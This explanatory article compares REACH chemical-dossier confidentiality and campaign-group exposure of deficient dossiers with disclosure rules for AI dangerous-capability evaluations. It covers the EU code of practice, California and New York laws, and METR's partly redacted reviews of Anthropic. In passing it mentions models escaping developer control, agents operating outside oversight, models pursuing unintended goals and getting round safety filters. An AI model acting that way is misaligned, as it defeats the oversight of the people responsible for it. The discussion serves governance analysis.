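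The data also go out of date. Cefic says lead and individual registrants have re-evaluated 5,833 dossiers since 2019 under a voluntary industry programme. Companies had added or planned to add new information to about 73 per cent of the dossiers they re-evaluated in 2024. The gaps that Arp and Hale found in 2019 may therefore have narrowed, but measuring the change would require a new screening of the register.

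## What have campaign groups exposed, and what followed?

In May 2019 the German environmental group BUND named 654 companies that it said were breaking EU law by selling chemicals without the required safety data. It built the list by combining an official German study, which had published only totals, with the registrants' names on ECHA's website.

### How BUND got from totals to names

The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency had examined the dossiers of all 1,814 substances registered at more than 1,000 tonnes a year by March 2014. They later added 2,053 dossiers from the 100 to 1,000 tonne band. Officials checked eight types of information in each dossier, including effects on fertility and persistence in the environment. BfR says that in the top band, officials on average found the information in order in about a third of these checks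 and important data missing in another third. They could not reach a conclusion in the rest.

According to EEB's *Named* (2019), a press release from the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups that includes BUND, the officials announced in 2015 that only one of the 1,814 dossiers met every requirement. That sounds much worse than a third, but the two figures are compatible. If each of the eight checks had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the expected number of dossiers passing all eight would be:

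1,814 × (1 ÷ 3)⁸ = 0.28

A dossier could therefore miss full marks because of a single gap, or because officials couldn't make up their minds about one item.

The announcement prompted BUND to make a freedom-of-information request. In March 2018 BfR gave it a list of 940 substances that it had "assessed as non-compliant", but refused to name the nearly 7,000 companies that had registered them, citing commercial confidentiality. (Noël (2019), in *Chemicals in Consumer Goods Are Seen Escaping Safety Checks*, says BUND's information came from ECHA, but EEB's account of a request to the German authorities is more detailed.)

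BUND then looked up the substances on ECHA's website. The German data were four years old, so it needed to know whether companies had filled the gaps in the meantime. The date that mattered was the lead registrant's last update, because its dossier contained the shared studies. ECHA usually did not show which registrant was the lead, and it did not say what an update had changed. Koester, in *Improvement of REACH Registration Dossiers*, gives the outcome:

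| What BUND could establish by April 2019 | Substances |
|---|---|
| The dossier had not changed since 2014 | 41 |
| The company had updated the dossier, but BUND could not tell whether it had filled the gap | 196 |
| BUND found no usable information | 703 |

BUND reasoned that the 41 unchanged dossiers must still be deficient, and identified 654 companies in them. Germany had the most, with 169. The list included BASF, Dow, SABIC, Ineos and ExxonMobil, all among the world's ten largest chemical companies, as well as L'Oréal, Michelin and the British retailer Superdrug. The 41 chemicals included methyl acetate, a solvent in glues and cosmetics, and dibutyl phthalate, a plastic softener that can harm unborn children. Because tonnages were published in bands, BUND could only put Europe's use of the 41 chemicals at between 12 and 121 million tonnes a year.

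Confidentiality claims were a fairly small obstacle for BUND. It found 124 cases in which a company's name was confidential, whereas more than 5,000 companies had registered the 703 substances whose status BUND could not check. BUND would have learned far more if ECHA had identified the lead registrants and published a history of each dossier.

### Were all 654 companies at fault?

EEB argues that every company in a joint submission is responsible for its gaps, not only the lead registrant. ECHA has also moved towards holding all members to account. Since 2019 it has sent its decisions on deficient dossiers to all the registrants concerned.

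But probably fewer than 654 companies were breaking the law. BfR mainly checked the extra requirements for high tonnages, and some co-registrants may have made or imported too little for these to apply. For example, the paint additive's lead registrant might make 2,000 tonnes a year while a retailer imports 5 tonnes. If the dossier has neither a 90-day rat study nor a valid reason for omitting it, the manufacturer has failed to meet its obligations, but the retailer did not have to provide the study. BUND could not tell such companies apart because ECHA does not publish each company's tonnage band.

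The list also depends on BfR's judgement, which came from a research project, not a formal compliance check. The German chemical industry association (VCI, 2015) objected that officials had judged the dossiers by the 2014 versions of ECHA's guidance, although companies had submitted them for the 2010 deadline, when ECHA was still developing most of that guidance. This is a reasonable defence for a company whose argument against running a test had met the 2010 standards. It is weaker for a company that had still not updated its dossier by 2019, because REACH requires companies to keep their registrations up to date.

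BfR warned that its results did not show that all the dossiers in question were incomplete, because REACH allows companies to omit some tests and requires them to avoid unnecessary animal experiments.

### How companies and authorities replied

BASF told Bloomberg that it had met its legal obligations and spent about 400 million euros on REACH. Ineos said it was working on the problem with the European trade association, Cefic. Jari Rosendal, chief executive of the Finnish water-treatment chemicals maker Kemira, said of the early years, "No one really told you how to do it."

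Cefic accepted that some dossiers needed work but objected to BUND naming companies. According to CHEManager's *CEFIC Working to Improve REACh Compliance*, Cefic's director general, Marco Mensink, called BUND's action "not helpful at all" because it shamed companies that were already improving their files. In *Chemiebranche will Qualität der REACH-Registrierungsdossiers verbessern* (2019), the German association VCI denied any breach of REACH. It said companies had followed the rule that animal tests are a last resort and had submitted other evidence instead.

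ECHA's director, Björn Hansen, responded to that argument in an interview in the same issue of VCI's magazine. He supported alternatives to animal tests, but said companies had relied on them more than the existing data justified, so many chemicals might look less hazardous than they are. He said this concern had been confirmed by tests that companies ran only after ECHA demanded them. That is a stronger reason to worry about the gaps than BUND's count of companies, because it concerns hazards that the dossiers had missed.

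Christel Musset, ECHA's director for registration, said the agency already published the names of the lead registrants of non-compliant dossiers and that BUND should have found them, though she conceded that they were hard to find. She and BUND may have been talking about different dossiers. ECHA can identify a dossier as non-compliant only after checking it, and BUND's 940 substances came from a German screening that covered many dossiers ECHA had not examined.

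ECHA also pointed out that some substances in the German study were already strictly controlled. For example, companies needed special authorisation to use dibutyl phthalate. A missing study matters less for a chemical that the EU is already phasing out, but the company must still provide it.

The German government had avoided naming companies when Green members of parliament asked about it in 2018. It replied in Deutscher Bundestag's *Qualitätsmängel bei der Chemikalien-Regulierung unter REACH* (2018) that ECHA handled the dossiers and the German states handled enforcement. It added that ECHA was considering how to make companies' inadequate efforts more visible.

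None of these replies shows how many of the 41 dossiers companies went on to correct.

### Who makes the chemicals on the SIN List?

ChemSec is the Swedish non-profit whose request for company names ended up in the General Court. Its SIN ("Substitute It Now") List contains chemicals that it believes meet the EU's criteria for substances of very high concern, whether or not the EU has recognised them. In December 2012, a month after ECHA began publishing company names, ChemSec looked up the registrants of every substance on the list.

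ChemSec then searched the internet for each company's owner and grouped subsidiaries under their parents. It counted a chemical once if a group made it at several sites, and counted it for both owners if two companies jointly owned a registrant. ChemSec's *The SIN Producers List* (2013) named 709 companies. The table shows five of them and how many substances each has on the EU's candidate list, the official list of substances of very high concern.

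| Company group | Entries on the SIN List | Substances on the candidate list |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Dutch Shell | 99 | 4 |
| ExxonMobil | 83 | 3 |
| INEOS | 70 | 5 |
| BASF | 45 | 18 |
| Dow | 32 | 6 |

Oil companies topped the ranking largely because of a change to the SIN List. ChemSec had left out many complex products of oil refining because it thought factories used nearly all of them as intermediates. Registration data showed that many had full registrations, so ChemSec added these in February 2013. The ranking depends heavily on which list is used. BASF came thirteenth by ChemSec's count, but it had more than four times as many officially recognised substances as Shell.

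The counts also do not account for volume. A company that makes 50,000 tonnes of one carcinogen scores lower than a company that imports two tonnes each of two others. ChemSec could not correct for this because ECHA does not publish individual tonnages.

ChemSec's list also names some only representatives instead of the manufacturers they act for. ChemSec tried to exclude firms that merely provide services, but the list still credits Harlan Laboratories, a contract research company, with 20 hazardous substances. It also includes NetSun, with a note that it represents 500 Chinese companies. ChemSec left out intermediates and registrations with confidential names.

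### How investors used the list

ChemSec's *The SIN Producers List for Investors* (2014) sorted companies by stock-market index and added the code that identifies each company's shares. In it, Abigail Herron of the fund manager Aviva Investors said that Aviva's meetings with a company's management often covered the company's exposure to SIN chemicals. In *ChemSec SIN Producers*, CSRHub, which compiles ratings of companies' social and environmental performance, lists the producer data as a source on 628 companies.

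ChemSec later developed ChemScore, a ranking of about 50 of the largest chemical companies. According to ChemSec (2023), a company can earn up to 48 points, 18 of which depend on the hazardous chemicals it makes and uses. The rest are for developing safer products, for management and transparency, and for avoiding controversies. French SIF's *ChemScore by ChemSec* names ECHA and the US Environmental Protection Agency as the sources of the production data.

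Aviva Investors worked with ChemSec on the ranking. In *Chemical compounds* (2020), its staff called general environmental and social ratings "a blunt tool" and said they liked to add detailed analyses by specialists. ICIS's *Investors’ concerns over hazardous chemicals grow, call for phase-out* (2022) reported that 47 asset managers had signed a letter urging chemical companies to phase out persistent chemicals. Investors were also worried about lawsuits and the cost of reformulating products, so the published registrations were only one influence on them.

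Some manufacturers also offer safer alternatives on ChemSec's online marketplace, and ChemSec's *Search the list of SIN producers* shows which ones do. Daikin is one of them, although 12 of its 13 listed chemicals are persistent.

It is much harder to show that the lists led companies to give up hazardous chemicals. The 2013 and 2014 editions used the same version of the SIN List, so their counts are comparable. BASF's count rose from 45 substances to 46 and ExxonMobil's from 83 to 86, while Total's fell from 74 to 73. One year is too short to expect much change, and a registration deadline in May 2013 brought in chemicals that companies may already have been making for years.

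Later counts are not comparable with earlier ones because the SIN List has grown from 626 entries to nearly 1,500, and the producer list now covers the United States as well as Europe. The Portuguese oil company Galp's count has dropped from 36 hazardous chemicals to 20, and the Japanese ink maker DIC's has risen from 3 to 20. A reader would have to go through the individual substances to tell how much of either change came from the company's own decisions.

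### Can outsiders see which companies comply?

ClientEarth complained in 2017 that ECHA did not tell the public which companies complied with REACH. This information matters to businesses as well as campaigners. For example, a toy manufacturer choosing between two suppliers of a plastic softener has good reason to prefer the one whose safety data have passed an official check.

ECHA now publishes more about its evaluations. Since 2019 its website has shown the "life cycle" of its decisions, according to Koester. In December 2019 ECHA published a list of more than 21,000 registered substances, sorted by what authorities intended to do about them. Some needed regulation, some needed more data, and others were a low priority. In 2025 ECHA added overviews of regulatory activity to ECHA CHEM, which make this kind of information easier to find.

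A reader can learn that ECHA has demanded a long-term fish test on a substance, and can find the registrants' names on the same website. When only the larger registrants must do the test, it is harder to tell which companies they are, because their individual tonnage bands are secret. The reader then depends on the public copy of the decision to name them.

A missing decision could also mean either that ECHA found no problems or that it never checked the dossier. ECHA could label each dossier "not checked", "checked, data requested" or "checked, no data requested", and say which types of study the check covered. This would answer most of ClientEarth's complaint without requiring any new toxicology studies. Labelling every company compliant or non-compliant would require ECHA to check every dossier.

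### Did publicity improve the dossiers?

A month after BUND published its list, ECHA and the European Commission announced that they would check far more dossiers. Earlier events suggest that something other than the list prompted this decision, despite the timing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | German officials publish their first totals |
| March 2018 | The Commission's review of REACH identifies deficient dossiers as a problem that needs prompt action |
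| October 2018 | The German authorities publish further results; the European Parliament debates them |
| December 2018 | ECHA adopts a strategy that includes raising the minimum number of checks |
| 21 May 2019 | BUND names 654 companies |
| June 2019 | ECHA and the Commission announce their action plan; Cefic launches its own programme |

Hansen said in his interview that in December 2018 ECHA had already adopted the aim of checking more dossiers. Euronews' *Hundreds of brands across EU breaking bloc's chemical safety rules* (2019) reported on 22 May, very soon after BUND's list became public, that the proportion checked would rise from 5 to 20 per cent. ECHA is unlikely to have worked out that target in so short a time.

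ECHA's *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan*, written with the Commission, cites ECHA's ten years of compliance checks, the Commission's review and the German study as its reasons, but does not cite BUND. A European Commission draft of the legal change also refers to the review and to BfR's data. The German totals, which named no companies, are therefore much more likely to have influenced policy than BUND's list of companies. The list may still have made it harder for ECHA or the Commission to back down.

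The plan raised the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check in each tonnage band from 5 to 20 per cent. The deadline was 2023 for registrations above 100 tonnes and 2027 for the rest. ECHA expected this to cover about 30 per cent of registered substances, because one check can deal with data that several companies share. ECHA also promised clearer decisions and asked member states to enforce them more firmly. The Commission wrote the new minimum into law in 2020 and, in a separate regulation that year, set deadlines for companies to update their dossiers.

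ECHA increased its checks by 50 per cent in 2019, according to Teknoscienze's *In 2019, ECHA increased the number of checks carried out*. According to CIRS Group's summary of the 2026 operation report, the checks covered 34.5 per cent of substances above 100 tonnes. The plan included an estimate that 35 to 40 per cent of those substances would need more data.

ECHA's demands for missing data probably improved many dossiers, because companies usually comply with them. According to ECHA, about 690 compliance checks from 2012 to 2017 ended with a notice that the company had supplied the information, compared with 114 statements that it had failed to. Companies were therefore already responding to legal demands before BUND published its list.

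The dossiers that BUND managed to trace point the same way. Companies had updated 196 of the 237 before BUND named anyone:

196 ÷ 237 = 83 per cent

By contrast, companies had updated only about 31 per cent of all 67,000 registrations by the end of 2017, according to the German government's reply. The comparison makes the 237 look better than it should, because they were high-volume substances with early deadlines, while the 67,000 include registrations by ordinary members of joint submissions, who have less to update. Many companies did revise their files without being publicly named, but the figure does not show whether they filled the gaps that BfR had found.

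Updates show no sign of a lasting surge since 2019. According to the action plan, ECHA received about 15,000 updates and 2,500 new dossiers for existing substances each year, or 17,500 in total. In 2025 it received 13,978 dossiers of all kinds. The two counts may not cover exactly the same submissions, and an update can add anything from a telephone number to a whole set of studies, so the fall does not mean that quality has declined.

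Cefic's voluntary programme gives better evidence of what companies changed. In 2024, about 73 per cent of re-evaluated dossiers had new or planned information, which suggests that the reviews were worthwhile and that many dossiers still had gaps five years after the public criticism. Cefic said it launched the programme in response to ECHA's findings, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA's Management Board Supports Efforts to Improve REACH Authorization*. This does not rule out some influence from BUND, since a trade association would be unlikely to credit a group that had just accused its members of breaking the law.

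ECHA could test the effect of naming companies more directly. Some of the 703 substances that BUND could not trace must also have had dossiers that nobody had updated since 2014, and ECHA knows which ones. It could compare how soon the lead registrants for those substances and for the 41 named substances filled the gaps. If the named companies acted sooner, even where ECHA had sent neither group a formal demand, that would be good evidence that publicity prompts companies to act.

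## What must AI developers disclose about dangerous capabilities, and to whom?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, or help people do it. Developers run many of these tests on their own models, just as chemical companies commission studies on their own chemicals. The EU, California and New York now have rules on how much of the results developers must publish and how much they must show officials.

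Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. It recruits 60 people without laboratory training and asks each to write a plan for growing a harmless virus by similar methods. Half can use the model, and the other half have only a web browser. Virologists mark the plans against a list of steps an amateur would have to get right. Nine of the 30 people with the model pass, compared with three of the 30 without it.

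If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Some readers might call the result inconclusive, while others might worry that the pass rate had tripled. Readers could not form either view if the developer published only the sentence "the model gave novices limited help".

To check the test properly, an outsider would also want the marking list, the conversations with the model and the settings. The settings matter because if the testers left the model's safety filters on, the result would understate what someone could do after getting round them. But publishing the marking list could help an attacker, so developers have a reason for secrecy that the owner of a rat study rarely has.

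### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A code of practice sets out the details. Developers can follow it or show compliance with the law in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, for instance by requesting information or access to a model. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers dangerous capabilities. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would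 have to meet these obligations.

A developer that follows the code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, by the time it puts the model on the market. For the virus test, the Model Report would have to include:

- the pass rates with and without the model
- the task, and how the virologists marked it
- what the testers did to draw out the model's full abilities
- at least five randomly chosen samples of what people typed and what the model answered

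Five samples are not many, but the developer cannot pick the most reassuring ones, and the AI Office can ask for more. The developer must also justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must outline the techniques it plans to use over the next six months, which would be useful information for its competitors.

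The developer may black out parts of the Model Report only where a national security law requires it, not to protect commercial secrets. Reports by outside testers are less certain to reach the AI Office, because the developer has to include them only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A confidentiality agreement between a developer and a tester could therefore keep a critical report from the AI Office.

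The public gets much less. The developer publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level. The developer may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. The code does not require it to mark what it has removed or explain why. The AI Office could compare the summary with the full Model Report, but the code sets no procedure for doing so. If the new model is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process, the developer does not have to publish a summary.

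Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, other confidential business information and public security when they handle the information they receive. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Developers that follow the code must keep their documentation for at least ten years, so a company could have the only copy of its evidence after officials delete theirs.

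Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, a researcher can make an access-to-documents request for a Model Report. The Commission could refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or public security. The emissions rule that led to the release of the glyphosate studies would not help the researcher, because a test of how well a model teaches virology does not concern releases into the environment.

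### California's rules on redaction

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also be of a specified type, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

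A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses these risks and what it does about them. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries, so "the model gave novices limited help" might be enough for the virus test.

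Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The summaries matter because a company may use a model for its own research for months before releasing it, which is when the transparency report is due. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Californians cannot obtain any of these submissions under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will produce an anonymised annual report on the incidents.

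California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows a developer to redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of information it has redacted and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

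Nobody has to approve a redaction, and the developer does not have to send the original to the state. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to a million dollars per violation if it fails to publish a compliant document, and the original would then be important evidence. But the attorney general first needs a reason to be suspicious, and may have little information except the developer's own description of what it removed. The law also protects staff who report serious risks, so an employee could provide that reason.

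A larger gap in the duty to explain is that it applies only when a developer redacts information from a document, while the law requires only summaries. A developer that blacks out the pass rates in the virus test has to describe and justify the redaction, but it owes no explanation if it writes a summary that never mentions them. Vague statements can be true, so the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't necessarily rule them out.

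### New York's version

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's law, including the grounds for redaction and the duty to explain redactions. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

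The most important difference for disclosure is that the New York office can make rules, including rules on what developers must report or publish. It could require pass rates and sample sizes in every transparency report. This would close much of the gap in California's law without new legislation.

| Item | Public? | Regulator only? | What may the developer redact? | Who checks the redactions? |
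|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: full Model Report | No | Yes, the AI Office | Only what national security law requires | The code does not assign this to anyone |
| EU: summary of the Model Report | Yes, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | No | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | No set procedure, but the AI Office has the full version |
| California and New York: framework and transparency report | Yes | No | Trade secrets; details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security; whatever another law requires | Nobody in advance, but the attorney general can sue |
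| California and New York: summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes | No specific rule | Not applicable |
| California and New York: incident reports | No, apart from anonymised information in an annual report | Yes | No specific rule | Not applicable |

### What developers published in 2026

Developers mostly describe their tests in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model, and California accepts it as a transparency report if it contains the required information. A risk report covers all of a company's models over a period of months.

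In September, METR (2026), a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, contributed a summary to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from the US company Anthropic. METR had assessed how well the model could do AI research. Developers treat this ability as a dangerous capability because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can test them.

METR based its outside assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

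Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, summarises the changes. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models pursuing unintended goals in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its assessment of known chemical and biological threats, after disclosing that one of its automated filters had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic would probably have omitted the gap if it had wanted only to look good.

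For AI research, Anthropic kept its estimate at "low" but was less confident than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for its models. A test can't show which model is more dangerous if nearly all of them get top marks. The company has to rely on other evidence, such as how much its own staff use the models and how fast its research is moving. Competitors would value that information far more than a test score, so the most important evidence is becoming harder to publish.

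Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, already had this problem. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, and METR thought the answers were weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough and people struggle to judge such things accurately.

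METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including the staff survey, the company's own research tests and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had given only summaries of the results and had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. A developer can therefore withhold most of its evidence without redacting anything, as the gap in California's law would allow.

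Outsiders can also compare developers' public statements. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, went through a draft of the EU's code measure by measure and collected relevant passages from leading companies' public documents. This is a good way to find out which companies have promised to take a particular measure, but it is much less useful for judging their evidence, because a company with a well-written policy may still run a poor test and may not publish the details that would reveal its flaws.

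### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got much more direct access to the evidence in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

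The team estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that the pace had probably doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings:

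12 × 1.9 = about 23 months of progress at the old pace

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, a simple calculation of what it would have been without AI's help is:

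1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old pace

METR stressed that this judgement was very uncertain. It is also among the hardest for outsiders to check, because they cannot tell from benchmark scores whether a model improved thanks to AI, extra computing power or a larger staff.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains the terms of METR's access. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

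Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research could guide its competitors, and if they all went faster, regulators and safety researchers would have less time to prepare. But the same reason fits Anthropic's commercial interests equally well. It could also be used to withhold evidence that would make the company look reckless, and a reader who sees only the redacted version cannot tell why the material was removed.

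METR reduced this problem by describing every redaction important to its conclusions, either in the text or in a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It admitted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

Readers could therefore check some of the work. They knew which kinds of evidence METR had used and had its estimates, with ranges. They could also compare the growth in Anthropic's scores with public benchmark results for its released models. But they had to trust METR on what the most informative internal evidence showed. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. Other specialists might have interpreted the redacted evidence differently, but they could not see it.

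The public learned about these redactions because METR had secured the right to disclose them. California requires developers to explain redactions only in documents they publish to comply with the law, so the requirement did not cover this document, which METR published. If an evaluator had accepted the same access without the right to disclose redactions, readers might not have known that anything was missing.

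Redaction does not always remove this much from an outside assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating outside their developers' control. METR reported that, except where the text noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The subject of the assessment probably explains much of the difference. A weakness in a company's monitoring is embarrassing, but a competitor gains less from knowing about it than from learning how to do research twice as fast.

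### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic also gave METR a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

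*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

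That is only 1.5 per cent below 2. METR's confidence interval for the growth in benchmark scores was 1.5 to 2.8, so measurements of this kind could not show whether Anthropic was above or below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But it left out the company's doubt about the most important point, and a "redacted" label would not necessarily have revealed this. Someone had to read both versions and be free to describe the difference. METR had already published a separate review of the August report's misalignment section on 20 October, so it was checking more than one of Anthropic's conclusions this way. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to give an outside reviewer the unredacted text. Under the EU's code, the AI Office receives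 the full Model Report, but the code does not require it to tell the public if the published summary sounds more confident than the full report.

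## Would the REACH division of evidence work for AI?

Much of the REACH division of evidence would work for AI, but AI would need a different split between public results and confidential methods. A toxicologist can learn a lot from the result of a standard rat study alone, whereas an AI test result means little unless the reader also knows how the developer ran the test, and some of those details could help someone build a weapon.

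Leigh Dodds's blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020) is an early comparison of the two. In its thought experiment, companies using AI for purposes such as facial recognition would register their systems, test them by agreed protocols, and share data and costs, as chemical companies do under REACH. Dodds did not discuss which evidence the public should see. Extending the comparison to REACH's confidentiality rules is an extrapolation that neither Dodds nor the AI researchers whose ideas resemble parts of those rules proposed.

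### Six rules to borrow

Under REACH, a company can't keep the result of a toxicity study confidential for any reason. An equivalent AI rule would require developers to publish the score from every dangerous-capability evaluation and state whether the model had reached the level they consider dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' safety policies, found that one company made no commitment to publish evaluation reports, though it would "aim to share relevant information" with governments about a serious unmitigated risk.

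Developers sometimes publish bad results. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and said it would initially limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. The main drawback of requiring publication is that attackers can learn from a result which model to try.

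REACH also has a closed list of items that companies may ask to keep offline. California's AI law instead lists reasons for redaction, such as trade secrets and public safety, and these reasons could apply to almost any sentence in a report. A closed list for AI might contain test questions, unfixed weaknesses, training data and the techniques that staff used to draw out a model's full abilities. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, offers a starting point by sorting the evidence from biological tests into three tiers: public, shared within trusted networks, and private. The list would go out of date as researchers invented new tests, so the regulator would need the power to amend it.

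An AI regulator could easily copy REACH's requirement to give written reasons for each claim, but could not so easily copy its fees. ECHA's highest fee for hiding a study summary is 5,846 euros, which would not deter a company with revenue of more than 500 million dollars. A much higher fee would penalise developers for keeping dangerous instructions off the internet. The regulator could charge only for commercial claims, but developers would then have a reason to present their trade secrets as security risks.

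Someone would therefore have to assess the claims. The small number of developers makes this manageable, since the drafters of the EU's code expected only 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. Suppose 15 developers each publish four reports a year, with ten claims in each:

15 × 4 × 10 = 600 claims

At two working days per claim, the work would take five or six people a year. Finding people with the right skills would be harder. *AI Regulation*, a paper from Stanford, argues that disclosure rules work only if agencies have the expertise and capacity to identify and verify the relevant information. The staff would also have to work quickly, because a review at ECHA can add four months to a case, and an AI developer may have replaced its model by then.

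ECHA can mark missing items because every dossier has the same fields. AI reports are mostly prose, so they would need a standard template first. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests, including the number of questions, the exact model version and the safeguards that were active. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer discloses the omission and gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The report then includes that body's statement about the detail.

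Such a template takes time to fill in, though McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. The marks can also reveal information, since a label such as "method for making the virus spread faster: withheld" would show an attacker what the model can do. For a similar reason, ECHA removes confidential uses without leaving a label. For AI, a broader label such as "test item withheld for security" would usually avoid this problem.

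Expiry dates would need the most adjustment. A developer that releases a model every three months would release 24 in the six years that REACH protects the names of new hazardous substances. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share a vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. That would suit many commercial secrets too. But instructions for growing a dangerous virus will be just as dangerous in ten years, and a developer can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Confidentiality claims on such information should be reviewed at set dates instead of expiring automatically.

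Published conclusions about AI also need a way to expire, which REACH results do not have. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold.

### Sorting the virus test

In the fictional virus test, nine of the 30 novices with the model passed, compared with three of the 30 without it. A system modelled on REACH could divide the evidence like this:

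| Evidence | Who sees it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
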